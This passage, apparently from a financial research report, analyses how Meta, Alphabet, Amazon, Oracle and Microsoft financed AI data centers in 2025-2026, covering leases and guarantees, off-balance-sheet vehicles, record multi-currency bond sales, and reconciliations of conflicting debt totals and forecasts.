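In *How to Read an AI Headline*, the research newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) tried to rebuild the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings and reached $3.18 trillion. Leases made up $1.14 trillion of this, including $329 billion at Microsoft. Guarantees for other companies were only $115 billion, or about 4%. The remaining $1.93 trillion was purchase contracts, such as Alphabet's $707 billion of orders for supplies, energy and content. In August, after the period these filings cover, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio, which nearly doubled the guarantees.

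Most of the $3 trillion is therefore not debt in the usual sense. An order for chips or electricity is future spending, and if Alphabet later sells bonds to pay for it, adding the order to the bonds counts the same money twice. Leases are much closer to borrowing, but all these totals are undiscounted. A 20-year lease at $1 billion a year adds $20 billion to them, although at an interest rate of 5% about $12.5 billion would cover it today. The Fed cautions that its figures are not directly comparable with debt on the balance sheet.

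The short leases at Hyperion, in Louisiana, are also a small part of Meta's total. On March 31, Meta had $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to its filing *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). By June 30 it had $279 billion, BTW Media reports, and in July it signed about $68 billion more, with terms of 18 to 20 years. Leases that long will produce large liabilities when they begin in 2027 and 2028. Most of Meta's commitments will therefore reach its balance sheet late, but much of the Hyperion liability may never appear there.

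### "Shadow borrowing" and how losses could spread

*Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, published in the Bank for International Settlements' quarterly review in March 2026, calls these deals "shadow borrowing", though its authors stress that the views are their own. A hyperscaler that builds its own data center has to raise the money at the start. In these deals, a financing vehicle raises the money, and the hyperscaler repays it over many years through payments that its accounts show as running costs. The paper argues that this is debt in economic terms, wherever it appears in the accounts.

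They are also concerned about who holds the debt. Private credit funds and insurers buy much of it, and banks provide the vehicles with credit lines, so trouble at a data center could hurt lenders who own no hyperscaler bonds. This could happen through refinancing. Clifford Chance describes a common pattern in which a bank or private credit fund lends the money for construction, and the developer sells bonds to repay that loan once the building is finished and leased. If bond buyers have lost interest in AI by then, the vehicle may have no way to repay its first lender. Private credit could also become scarce, since funds tend to lend freely in good times and pull back in bad ones.

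The last route is the guarantees. Meta would be most likely to leave its Louisiana campus if AI needed less computing power than the company had expected. Other companies would probably be giving up data centers at the same time, so the campus would fetch a low price. The guarantee payments would then fall due just when the companies' own businesses were doing badly. The BIS paper doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. The Fed raised similar concerns in November.

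### Testing the case for the deals on the Louisiana lease

Defenders of these arrangements can answer that the companies disclose them, that valuable buildings back the debt, and that a tenant can get out of a lease in ways that a borrower cannot get out of a bond.

The first point mostly holds for Louisiana. Meta's filings give the rent, the length of the leases, the guaranteed amount and the maximum loss, and professional investors use this information. Anders Persson, who runs bond investments at the asset manager Nuveen, told Gerut that his firm effectively treats such leases as debt. But Meta doesn't publish an estimate of what it will probably have to pay. Moody's would like to see how that estimate changes over time, because a rise would be an early sign of trouble.

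The outside appraisal that S&P relied on valued the buildings above the guaranteed amount. This is good evidence that Meta would pay nothing if it left in a healthy market, but weak evidence of what it would pay in a downturn. The campus will not open until 2029, and few other companies could use 2 gigawatts of computing space. Its price would depend on demand for AI, which would also affect whether Meta stays.

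The right to leave early can save Meta money. In the middle column of the example above, Meta pays $10 billion to leave. Under a full 20-year lease, the remaining 16 years of rent would cost it the equivalent of about $31 billion in 2033, at a 6% interest rate, though it could presumably recover part of that by finding another tenant.

If Meta had built the data center with its own bonds, it would owe $24 billion and lose $9 billion by selling the campus for $15 billion, almost the same as the $10 billion it pays under the guarantee. If the campus were worth $35 billion, an owner would gain $11 billion, while Meta would get only a fifth of that through its share of the venture. So Meta has kept most of an owner's risk of loss and given up most of the possible gain. "Shadow borrowing" seems a fair name for this deal, though it describes an ordinary chip order poorly.

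S&P can reasonably count the guarantee in support of the A+ rating while adding nothing to Meta's debt, because a guarantee is valuable even if it will probably never be used. However, a slump in AI could bring claims on many of these guarantees at once.

### Oracle's data center in Michigan

PIMCO also provided $14 billion of debt for a data center project in Michigan built for Oracle. Clifford Chance, which advised on this deal as well, puts it in the same category as the Louisiana deal. In both, a hyperscaler with an investment-grade rating rents the campus directly and backs the rent payments, so the debt's rating depends on the tenant's. Careful drafting of the lease can bring the debt's rating closer to the tenant's, but not above it.

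The method produced debt rated A+ when Meta was the tenant. With Oracle as the tenant, the highest possible rating was much lower, because Oracle itself was still rated Baa2 in early 2026. Investors who already own Oracle's bonds gain little safety by lending to the Michigan project, because Oracle has to pay on both. In April 2026, PIMCO was planning to sell some of the project's debt to other large investors, according to Bloomberg's *AI Juggernaut Rumbles on Even as Markets Whipsaw* (2026).

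Investors seem to charge more when the tenant's promise to pay rent is weaker. Clifford Chance compares two projects by the same developer that came to market about six weeks apart. The tenant in Texas was an investment-grade hyperscaler. The tenant at River Bend, in Louisiana, had no credit rating, but a hyperscaler guaranteed its rent. The River Bend debt paid about 20 basis points more, though the firm warns that timing and construction arrangements also differed. Developers have to sell high-yield notes when a hyperscaler's support starts late or is missing.

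Oracle also has the most to lose if rating agencies start to treat these commitments as debt. IFR considered Moody's approach unlikely to threaten the ratings of the other four companies soon, because they had borrowed little for their size. Oracle had borrowed more for its size. If its leases lowered its rating, the rating of the Michigan debt would probably fall too, and the next developer to build for Oracle would have to pay its lenders more.

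## January to May 2026: record bond sales in six currencies

Oracle was the first of the five companies to sell bonds in 2026, but first it had to reassure its lenders. Its bonds had traded like junk bonds for weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). On February 1, Oracle (2026) announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half of it from shares and share-linked securities, and that it planned only one sale of investment-grade bonds. The next day it sold $25 billion of bonds, and orders of about $129 billion beat the record Meta had set in October. The share sales reassured bondholders because Oracle doesn't have to repay money raised from shareholders. The plan for a single bond sale probably helped too, since buyers had less reason to fear that Oracle would soon sell more bonds on better terms.

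Alphabet sold $20 billion of bonds in seven parts on February 9. The annual interest comes to about $961 million, almost exactly what Oracle pays on the $18 billion it borrowed in September. The banks first offered the 40-year bond at a spread of 120 basis points and sold it at 95, according to the newsletter writer navnoorbawa (2026). Over the next day Alphabet added £5.5 billion of sterling bonds and 3.055 billion Swiss francs (CHF), its first bonds in either currency.

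### Amazon, Meta and the sales in May

IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026) reports that the war in the Middle East had completely shut the US market for new bonds on Monday, March 9. On Tuesday Amazon sold $37 billion of bonds in 11 parts, and on Wednesday it sold €14.5 billion ($16.9 billion) in eight parts, the largest corporate bond sale ever in euros. The combined $53.8 billion beat the $49 billion Verizon raised in 2013.

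Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, enough to push its free cash flow below zero, and to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. It may therefore have used some of the money from its bond sale to buy a stake in OpenAI instead of building data centers. The sale brought Amazon's debt to $122 billion, up from $58 billion at the end of October. The banks earned $84.7 million on the dollar bonds, or about 0.23% of the amount sold.

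Investors ordered about $126 billion of the dollar bonds, 3.4 times the amount sold, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). IFR puts orders for the dollar and euro bonds together at $158 billion, which MUFG's *Corporate Credit Notably Resilient to Formidable Structural Headwinds* (2026) ranks as the largest order book of all time. That leaves only roughly €27 billion for the euro bonds, not quite twice the amount sold, though the two counts may come from different times in the sale. Amazon also had to pay euro investors somewhat more than Alphabet did, according to GlobalCapital's *Amazon delivers record breaking euro bond debut* (2026).

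Meta sold $25 billion of bonds on April 30. The banks initially offered a spread of as much as 180 basis points on the 40-year bond, according to MT Newswires' *Meta Commences Six-Part High-Grade US Debt Sale, Seeks Up to $25 Billion* (2026). Banks had cut the opening spread on Oracle's and Alphabet's longest bonds by 25 to 28 basis points. A similar cut would have left Meta paying a spread of about 150 basis points, compared with 110 for the same maturity six months earlier. By the end of June, Meta's long bonds traded in line with those of many companies rated BBB, although Meta was rated AA-, according to Aviva Investors (2026). The asset manager attributes this to Meta's heavy spending, its narrower business and doubts about how it will make money from AI.

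Alphabet borrowed abroad again on May 5, selling €9 billion and 8.5 billion Canadian dollars (C$) of bonds. The following week, its executives stayed up all night to pitch a yen bond sale to investors in Tokyo, according to Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo* (2026). The bonds listed in Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of May 11 add up to C$8.5 billion, and those in its May 21 report add up to ¥576.5 billion (roughly $4 billion), but the totals given in its filings are C$9.5 billion and ¥576.9 billion.

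On June 8 Amazon agreed to sell C$14 billion of bonds, about US$10 billion. Wealth Professional's *Tech giant raises $14 billion in Canada's largest corporate bond sale* (2026) describes a market that was already growing quickly. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists coupons on the 7-, 10- and 30-year bonds that match those Alphabet offered a month earlier.

| Sale | Date | Amount (billion) | Longest maturity (years) | Coupon on longest bond | Spread on longest bond (basis points) | Orders (billion) |
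|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, dollars | February 2 | $25 | – | – | – | $129 |
| Alphabet, dollars | February 9 | $20 | 40 | 5.750% | 95 | – |
| Alphabet, sterling | February 10 | £5.5 | 100 | 6.125% | 120 | £30 |
| Alphabet, Swiss francs | February 10 | CHF 3.055 | 25 | 1.8675% | – | – |
| Amazon, dollars | March 10 | $37 | 50 | – | 130 | $126 |
| Amazon, euros | March 11 | €14.5 | 38 | 4.850% | – | About €27 |
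| Meta, dollars | April 30 | $25 | 40 | – | Up to 180 at opening | – |
| Alphabet, euros | May 5 | €9 | 37 | 4.800% | – | – |
| Alphabet, Canadian dollars | May 5 | C$8.5 | 30 | 5.000% | – | – |
| Alphabet, yen | Closed May 21 | ¥576.5 | 40 | 4.599% | – | – |
| Amazon, Swiss francs | By May 31 | CHF 2.8 | 25 | – | – | – |
| Amazon, Canadian dollars | June 8 | C$14 | 30 | 5.000% | – | – |

Without Amazon's Canadian bonds, these sales add up to roughly the $159 billion that Dealogic counted by early June. Microsoft sold none.

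### Why US companies borrow abroad

Alphabet and Amazon did all of the foreign-currency borrowing, while Oracle and Meta borrowed only in dollars. Bonds in other currencies made up more than a third of the roughly $170 billion that the companies had raised by June 26, according to Aviva Investors. TNW's *Big Tech’s AI debt just hit $350bn* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers sold no foreign-currency bonds in 2024.

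Selling bonds in other currencies reaches investors who would buy few dollar bonds. A British insurer that owes pensions in pounds, for example, wants interest paid in pounds. Some European funds also had few technology companies to choose from at home. Nicolas Forest of the asset manager Candriam told Reuters (*AI debt sales reshape global corporate bond markets*, 2026) that he was buying Big Tech's euro bonds for that reason.

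Buyers in each country also prefer bonds of different lengths. About 80% of Alphabet's yen bonds fall due within seven years. In sterling, 41% of the money came from bonds of 32 years or more. A company that needs both short and long loans can raise some of each in the market where buyers prefer that length.

John Servidea, a JPMorgan banker who worked on several of these sales, told Reuters that borrowing abroad also lets the companies wait longer between dollar sales. This could save them millions of dollars in interest. For example, if selling another $16.9 billion in dollars instead of euros had raised the rate on Amazon's $37 billion of dollar bonds by 5 basis points, Amazon would have paid an extra $18.5 million a year.

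It is harder to judge whether the foreign bonds themselves are cheaper, because coupons in different currencies are not comparable. Alphabet's 10-year bonds pay 4.800% in US dollars, 4.350% in Canadian dollars, 3.189% in yen and 1.2525% in Swiss francs. Swiss interest rates are low for everyone, and a company that earns dollars would lose much or all of the saving from a franc bond if the franc rose. Spreads are a better guide. Sven Wagner, a portfolio manager at Swisscanto, told Morningstar that Amazon's spreads in francs were clearly above its spreads in dollars. Servidea said rates abroad were sometimes lower than in the United States and otherwise about the same.

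### Turning a euro bond into dollar debt

A company can remove most of the exchange-rate risk with a currency swap, in which it and a bank exchange payments in different currencies.

Suppose a company sells €1 billion of 10-year bonds with a 3.5% coupon, when one euro costs $1.16. It wants dollars and would have to pay 5.0% to borrow them directly. A bank offers a swap at a dollar rate of 4.9%.

| | Company pays the bank | Bank pays the company |
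|---|---|---|
| First day | €1 billion | $1.16 billion |
| Each year | $56.8 million | €35 million |
| After 10 years | $1.16 billion | €1 billion |

The company passes the euros on to its bondholders, so in effect it has borrowed $1.16 billion at 4.9%. After the swap, it saves only 0.1 percentage points compared with a dollar bond, or about $1.2 million a year. The euro bond's coupon was 1.5 points lower, but the other 1.4 points came from the difference between interest rates in the two currencies, which the bank charges for in the swap.

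In return, the amount the company must repay in dollars no longer depends on the exchange rate. If one euro costs $1.30 when the bond falls due, a company without a swap needs $1.30 billion to repay a €1 billion bond that raised $1.16 billion. With the swap, it still needs $1.16 billion.

The swap still leaves the company with some risk. It owes its bondholders euros, so if the bank failed when the euro was at $1.30, the company would have to buy euros at that price and could lose around $140 million. To limit such losses, the two sides of a swap often post collateral to each other as its value changes. But a fall in the euro to $1.05 could then require the company to post about $110 million in cash, years before the bond was due. The fall would also make its euro debt cheaper in dollars, offsetting the payment, but the company would still need the cash at the time. If it bought back the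 bond early, it could also be left with a swap it no longer needed and would have to pay to cancel.

It is unclear how much Alphabet and Amazon used swaps. Morningstar describes borrowing in euros and swapping into dollars as cheaper for US companies. But Giulio Baratta of BNP Paribas, which led bond sales for both companies, told Reuters that they were mainly keeping the money in the currency they had raised. Baratta is in a better position to know, and his account is plausible because both companies have costs and customers abroad. If Amazon pays its European bills with borrowed euros and the interest with euros from European customers, it needs no swap. It can then spend more of its dollars on data centers in the US, so European savers may be helping to pay for those data centers even if their euros stay in Europe.

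### Alphabet's 100-year sterling bond

The longest of Alphabet's sterling bonds raised £1 billion and falls due in 2126. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Tech’s First 100-Year Bond Since Dot-Com Era* (2026) identifies it as the first 100-year bond from a technology company since Motorola's in 1997. Governments and universities usually sell such bonds. Companies rarely do because a takeover or a new technology can end a business long before the debt falls due, as The Edge Singapore explains. Motorola was a leading maker of mobile phones when it sold its bond, and it split in two 14 years later.

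Alphabet pays 6.125% interest on its 100-year bond, which is 1.2 percentage points more than the British government pays and comes to £61.25 million a year, according to Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026). The main buyers were pension funds and insurance companies, according to TechRepublic's *Alphabet Launches Rare 100-Year Bond to Fund Massive AI Push*.

These investors have promised to pay people incomes for decades, and the cost of those promises in today's money rises when interest rates fall. For a pension fund whose promises are worth £100 million today and have a duration of 16, a fall in yields of one percentage point adds about £16 million to that cost. If the fund holds £100 million of five-year bonds, with a duration of about 4.2, it gains only about £4 million and is left about £12 million short. Alphabet's 100-year bond has a duration of about 16.3 at its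 issue price, so £100 million of it would gain about £16 million and roughly cover the increase. Government bonds can do this too, but they pay less.

The bond's duration is not much higher than that of a 30-year bond, because money due in a hundred years is worth very little now. At an interest rate of 6.125%, the £1 billion that Alphabet must repay in 2126 is worth about £2.6 million today. Interest over the first 50 years makes up about 95% of the bond's value. Buyers have to believe that Alphabet will keep paying for several decades, but what happens to it in the 22nd century hardly affects the price.

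That also makes the bond weak evidence about the future of AI. Like Meta's bondholders, the buyers get the same interest however well AI turns out, as long as the company can pay. Alphabet also didn't depend on this bond, which supplied only about 4% of the money the company raised in February.

The bond is better evidence of how widely Alphabet was looking for lenders. Gordon Kerr, a strategist at the rating agency KBRA, told Bloomberg that the company wanted to reach every possible type of lender, according to TechRepublic. Investors had ordered more than £5.75 billion of the bond, over seven times the £750 million the banks then expected to sell, and Alphabet ended up selling more than £750 million. But Greg Venizelos, a strategist at the wealth manager St James's Place, called demand "solid rather than exceptional" in City AM's *Google’s 100-year bond ‘plays into’ AI bubble fears* (2026),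 because the bond was not trading at a notable premium after the sale. That later price is probably a better test of demand than the orders, since investors often order more than they expect to receive.

Kevin SigRist, who runs North Carolina's $143 billion pension system, told Gerut that the system held less hyperscaler debt than its benchmark because spreads were "very, very tight" and longer bonds paid little extra.

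### Alphabet and Amazon in foreign bond markets

By May 31 Alphabet was the seventh-largest borrower in the main index of non-financial euro corporate bonds that Reuters cites, and the fourth-largest in the sterling corporate index. It was also among the top ten in francs and yen, and Amazon was eighth in francs. In the smaller markets, one or two bond sales were enough to reach these rankings. Together, the two companies' bonds made up over 4% of the Swiss franc market and about 3% of Canadian investment-grade corporate bonds by early July, according to Aviva Investors.

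Since early 2025, Canada's main bond index has included new "maple" bonds, which foreign companies sell in Canadian dollars. Funds that track the index therefore had to buy some of Alphabet's and Amazon's bonds. The two companies still made up only about 0.84% of the index, because it also contains government debt.

Morgan Stanley expected hyperscalers to borrow about €50 billion in euros in 2026. Reuters reported that this could help the United States overtake France as the largest source of corporate debt in the euro market. TNW turned that into a forecast that Big Tech alone would overtake France, which is very unlikely for a group with little more than 1% of the market. By early September the companies had raised €23.5 billion, less than half of the forecast, according to GlobalCapital's *Don’t fear the Reverse Yankees* (2026). ("Reverse Yankees" are bonds that US companies sell in foreign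 currencies.)

### Do European companies pay more as a result?

If European investors have a fixed amount to lend, lending to Amazon leaves less for European companies, which may then have to offer higher yields. *Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this could happen. A large supply of new bonds could push up yields for the hyperscalers and for companies with similar ratings. Investors near their limits could sell other companies' bonds to make room. Index funds would have to shift money into hyperscaler bonds as those bonds became a larger share of the index.

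European Central Bank staff found little sign up to August 2026 that hyperscalers' borrowing was crowding out other companies. Cover ratios for euro area companies stayed strong all year, and other companies' spreads were stable while hyperscalers' spreads edged up. So far, the hyperscalers seem to have raised their own borrowing costs more than anyone else's.

In May, the Dutch bank ING chose to sell bonds on the same day as Alphabet's €9 billion sale. Its managers had discussed whether to risk it, according to GlobalCapital's *Fear not the hyperscalers*, but investors ordered €8.7 billion of ING's bonds. In a busy week in September, investors ordered 3.4 times the amount of bonds that European companies offered and about 3 times the amount that US companies offered. These are single episodes, and a bank's bonds may appeal to different investors from a technology company's.

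There are some signs, however, that hyperscalers could crowd out other borrowers. They accounted for 15% of the growth in euro area investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds in the year to March 2026, far more than their share of the market. Another ECB analysis found early evidence that insurers and pension funds were holding slightly more of these bonds than the bonds' index weight, which could leave less money for other borrowers over time. Duquerroy and colleagues also mention reports that some European companies avoided selling bonds on the same days as the hyperscalers. Choosing another day is a minor change, but it gets harder as the big sales become more frequent.

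BNP Paribas expected spreads on all investment-grade euro bonds to widen by 6 basis points by the end of 2026, according to TNW's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market* (2026). A company that sells €500 million of bonds would pay an extra €300,000 a year. The forecast also reflects heavy government borrowing, so Big Tech would cause only part of the increase. Startups rarely sell investment-grade bonds, so the warning in TNW's earlier article that even they could end up paying more seems overstated.

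The American bond sales had probably added little or nothing to European companies' borrowing costs by the summer. Nobody can observe what those companies' spreads would have been without the sales, so a small effect would be easy to miss.

In Japan, Alphabet's sale set a record for yen bonds from a foreign company, but only 9% of the debt had a maturity of more than 10 years, so it added little long-term debt to the market. The more lasting change in Japan and Europe may be in what local investors own. David Zahn, who runs European bond investments at Franklin Templeton, told Reuters that any problems with AI would probably make these markets more volatile. A Swiss or Japanese fund that tracks its home market now carries some of that risk, whether or not its managers have a view on AI.

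## June 2026: the $159 billion count and the $570 billion forecast

Most June headlines relied on two numbers. Dealogic counted $159 billion of bonds from the five companies so far in 2026, and Morgan Stanley forecast nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt worldwide for the whole year. The two numbers cover different borrowers and kinds of debt.

*Wall Street Is Rushing to Fund the AI Bonanza*, the Wall Street Journal article with Dealogic's count, also gave totals of $108 billion for 2025 and $17 billion for 2024. These figures cover bonds in every currency, regardless of how the companies used the money. The $159 billion excludes Amazon's C$14 billion bond sale in Canada because Amazon was still preparing it when the article came out.

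### How much each company borrowed

The individual sales divide between the companies as follows, with foreign bonds converted at roughly the exchange rates of the time.

| January to early June 2026, $ billion | Dollar bonds | Bonds in other currencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 37 | 20 | 57 |
| Alphabet | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| Meta | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Oracle | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | 0 |
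| All five | 107 | 52 | 159 |

Data from a second firm, LSEG, agree with the $159 billion count. Murugaboopathy (2026) uses these data to report that the four borrowers had sold about $194 billion in bonds by July 7. Amazon's Canadian bonds (about $10 billion) and its $25 billion sale in July account for the whole increase.

Alphabet sold the fewest dollar bonds of the four but came second overall, so a count that leaves out bonds in other currencies misses most of its borrowing. 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news item from July, gives about $53 billion for Amazon and $20 billion for Alphabet. The Amazon figure includes euro bonds, but the Alphabet figure covers only its February dollar sale.

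Meta's $30 billion and Oracle's $18 billion bond sales took place in autumn 2025, though some reports count them as 2026 sales. S&P Global, the rating agency's parent company, reports that Meta had raised $62 billion of debt since 2022, nearly half of it in 2025, which fits a $30 billion sale that year. The mistake is easy to miss because the two sales total $48 billion, close to the correct 2026 total of $50 billion for the two companies. Oracle's often-quoted $43 billion "since September" combines its sales from both years.

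GlobalCapital's *Hyperscalers all the way down* cites a lower Dealogic total of just over $130 billion in 2026, for a group with Nvidia in place of Microsoft. Nvidia sold bonds and Microsoft did not, so the swap should have raised the total. This count therefore probably covers only dollar bonds, which would leave at least $23 billion for Nvidia after the other four companies' $107 billion.

### "More in five months than in the last five years"

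Duprey's headline claim holds if the $159 billion is compared with the roughly $150 billion of bonds sold from 2020 to 2024. But the five years before 2026 were 2021 to 2025, and the companies sold $108 billion of bonds in 2025 alone.

Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers* publishes yearly totals that the fund manager Vanguard calculated from Bloomberg data.

| Year | Vanguard ($ billion) | Dealogic ($ billion) |
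|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50.0 | – |
| 2021 | 41.7 | – |
| 2022 | 47.9 | – |
| 2023 | 17.2 | – |
| 2024 | 20.1 | 17 |
| 2025 | 93.3 | 108 |
| 2026 | 132 (to July 31) | 159 (to early June) |

Dealogic's totals for 2024 and 2025 add up to $125 billion. Adding Vanguard's figure for 2023 brings the total to about $142 billion, and adding its 2022 figure brings it to about $190 billion. So the companies borrowed more in five months than in the previous three years, but less than in the previous four. Vanguard counted $220.2 billion for 2021 through 2025.

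Even the comparison with 2020 to 2024 depends on who is counting. Bank of America counts about $140 billion for those years, but Vanguard's figures add up to $176.9 billion, more than the companies had sold by early June. Vanguard seems to count only dollar bonds, since the $107 billion in the first table plus Amazon's $25 billion in July equals Vanguard's $132 billion exactly. That should make its totals lower than Dealogic's, yet its total for 2024 is higher, so the two must also differ on which dollar bonds they include. Given such differences, a margin of $9 billion is too small to be reliable. By July 7, though, LSEG's count had reached $194 billion, above even Vanguard's total for 2020 to 2024.

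Vanguard's figures also show that borrowing was unusually low in 2023 and 2024. The companies borrowed only $37 billion in those two years, compared with about $140 billion in the previous three. The $159 billion is more than nine times Dealogic's total for 2024, but only about three times Vanguard's for 2020.

Duprey also calculates a 47% rise over 2025, which is correct if the 2025 total was $108 billion. Against Bank of America's $121 billion, the rise would be 31%. Both percentages understate the change because they compare five months of 2026 with all of 2025. Eufinger and Sakasai count about $90 billion of borrowing after August 2025, which leaves about $18 billion of the $108 billion for the first eight months. The companies therefore borrowed at least eight times as much in the first five months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025.

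The article also repeats a comparison with the railroad expansion of the 1850s, but wrongly applies it to the five companies' borrowing. The Journal had written that four companies' spending on AI infrastructure was larger relative to the economy than the railroad expansion. That spending was more than $670 billion in 2026, over four times what the five companies had borrowed.

### Why the totals for 2025 disagree

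Bank of America's $121 billion total for 2025, which Reuters journalist Tracy describes as US corporate bonds, includes $27 billion of debt for Meta's data center in Louisiana. Without that debt, the total is $94 billion, close to Vanguard's $93.3 billion. Dealogic's $108 billion is about $15 billion higher than Vanguard's figure, and Alphabet's euro bonds from November 2025 account for about half of the difference.

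Bank of America's $121 billion total for 2025 includes $27 billion of Louisiana debt that Dealogic's $108 billion total leaves out. It also appears to omit about $14 billion of mostly foreign bonds that Dealogic included. Either total is reasonable for 2025, but only Dealogic's is comparable to the $159 billion.

Two much larger totals for 2025 cover other groups of borrowers. Data center owners and operators issued $182 billion of debt, up from about $92 billion in 2024, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Reuters' *AI spending spree drives global tech debt issuance to record high* (2025), also using Dealogic data, gives $428.3 billion for all technology companies worldwide up to the first week of December. The five hyperscalers sold about a quarter of that, and many of the other companies borrowed for reasons unrelated to AI.

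### Morgan Stanley's forecast

On June 10, Morgan Stanley forecast that AI-related debt issuance would more than double in 2026, to nearly $570 billion, according to *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (Ajmera, 2026). The bank had counted nearly $236 billion by May 31, four times the total for the same months of 2025.

If all of Dealogic's $159 billion falls within that $236 billion, the hyperscalers accounted for about two thirds of the larger total and other borrowers for about $77 billion. Those other borrowers included chip companies, and Morgan Stanley noted that their financing was moving toward shorter deals that borrowers repay in full over time. Developers were selling high-yield bonds to build data centers. Newer AI cloud companies were borrowing from banks and private credit funds to buy chips, although it is less clear whether Morgan Stanley counted those loans.

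The bank expected borrowing to pick up in the second half of the year because it thought hyperscalers' capital spending would pass $1 trillion in 2027. Companies often raise money before they need it, as Meta did in October 2025. The bank expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend $700 billion in 2026.

The $570 billion forecast required little acceleration in borrowing. Borrowers had raised about $47 billion a month from January to May, a pace that would have produced $566 billion over the full year. To reach $570 billion, they needed about $48 billion a month from June to December. Since bond sales usually slow down in August and late December, some of the other months would have had to be very busy to maintain that average.

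Morgan Stanley's $570 billion forecast implies that year-over-year growth in borrowing would slow after May. Borrowing quadrupled in the first five months of 2026, but the forecast implies growth of about half, or somewhat more, for June to December. If $570 billion was more than double the 2025 total, that total was below $285 billion. About $59 billion of it came in the first five months of 2025, so at most $226 billion came later that year.

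Morgan Stanley also thought expectations of supply were driving most of the movement in bond prices. A fund manager who expects Amazon to sell another $25 billion of bonds next month has a reason to wait, or to ask for a higher yield today. Forecasts like this one can therefore affect what the companies pay to borrow.

### Whether the forecast came true

Later counts of AI-related borrowing were much higher, but most of them measured something different.

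| Counter | Period in 2026 | What it counts | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | To May 31 | AI-related debt worldwide | 236 |
| Goldman Sachs | To about July 22 | AI-related debt | 489 |
| AFP | January to September | Technology companies' borrowing | About 500 |
| Federal Reserve | To October | Debt tied to "advanced computing" | Over 680 |
| Unnamed market estimate | Published November 28 | AI-related debt | 599 |

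中财网 reports Goldman Sachs's figure of $489 billion. If the two banks had counted the same things, borrowers would have raised $253 billion in just over seven weeks, more than in the previous five months. Hyperscalers accounted for only about $35 billion of the increase by July 7.

Goldman attributed about 40% of its total, or about $196 billion, to the large cloud companies, which is almost the same as LSEG's count. The two banks therefore seem to have similar figures for these companies but not for other borrowers, who account for about $293 billion in Goldman's July count and $77 billion in Morgan Stanley's May count. Goldman also counted nearly $200 billion of private-market data center deals since the start of 2025. If it included the 2026 deals in its total and Morgan Stanley did not, that would explain part of the gap.

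The AFP figure comes from The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026), which counts the $500 billion from January 2026. An AI-generated summary above the article counts it from 2024, which would spread it over almost three years.

The $680 billion of debt the Federal Reserve counted was about five times its total for all of 2023, Lichtenberg reports. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Fed included public sales and Rule 144A bonds, which companies can sell to large institutions without registering them with the SEC. The Fed left out Section 4(a)(2) placements, which borrowers negotiate privately with a few lenders. Investment-grade technology companies issued most of the debt, according to 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026).

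A running total cannot fall from $680 billion in October to $599 billion in November, so those two counts must also use different definitions. The $599 billion count is the closest to Morgan Stanley's forecast, but EconoTimes does not say who compiled it or list the borrowers.

Both figures are above $570 billion, and the Fed's had passed that level with two months of the year left. The Fed may have counted a wider group than Morgan Stanley did, and Goldman certainly seems to have, so the Fed's figure does not show that Morgan Stanley's forecast was $110 billion too low. It is safer to conclude that AI borrowing as a whole continued after June and that the forecast was probably not too high.

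The expected second-half rise in borrowing is more doubtful for the hyperscalers themselves. At their pace up to early June, they would have sold about $380 billion of bonds in 2026. In July, Murugaboopathy reported a Goldman forecast of roughly $250 billion for the year, which would leave only $56 billion to be sold after July 7 if Goldman was counting bonds in all currencies. EconoTimes gives a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the year. Even the top of that range implies a clear slowdown, despite Microsoft's return to the bond market at the end of October. If total AI-related debt still reached Morgan Stanley's figure, other borrowers probably accounted for a larger share of it than in the spring.

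None of these totals measures how much the borrowers owe. The Fed put outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing, including bonds from earlier years, at more than $1.1 trillion in October. Fed Governor Michael Barr expected the debt on the balance sheets of seven large technology companies, including Broadcom and Nvidia, to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) has them passing that level by the middle of the year. The $800 billion figure covers all of the companies' debt, including debt unrelated to AI.

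### Forecasts for 2027

Goldman expected the five companies to sell $400 billion of bonds in 2027, 60% more than its forecast for 2026. The bank assumed their borrowing would equal about a third of capital spending in 2026 and 35% in 2027, so nearly all of the increase would come from higher spending. At 35%, $400 billion of bonds implies capital spending of about $1.14 trillion. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expected slightly less, $1.08 trillion, according to Chief Investment Officer. Applying Goldman's 35% to that figure gives $378 billion of bonds.

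The Straits Times reports a much larger Goldman forecast of $1.2 trillion for 2027. It is three times the forecast for the five companies, so it presumably covers AI-related debt from all borrowers. The hyperscalers would then account for about a third of the total, compared with about 40% in Goldman's July count. Comparing the $1.2 trillion with the $159 billion count of June 2026 would greatly exaggerate the expected growth.

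Forecasts of this borrowing can change quickly. In November 2025, Bank of America expected hyperscalers to issue $100 billion of debt in 2026, and by February it had raised its forecast from $140 billion to $175 billion, according to Tracy. Counting foreign bonds, the companies had passed $175 billion by early July. If the forecast covered only dollar bonds, as the bank's total for 2025 seems to, they had not reached $140 billion by the end of July.

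Analysts also expected capital spending to level off, at $1.19 trillion in 2028 and slightly less in 2029 and 2030. If they are right and the companies' cash flow keeps growing, 2027 could be close to the peak for new borrowing. Goldman thought borrowing might reach a limit before then, because investors might already hold as much debt from these few companies as they want.

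## June 2026: how much of the US bond market AI borrowing had become

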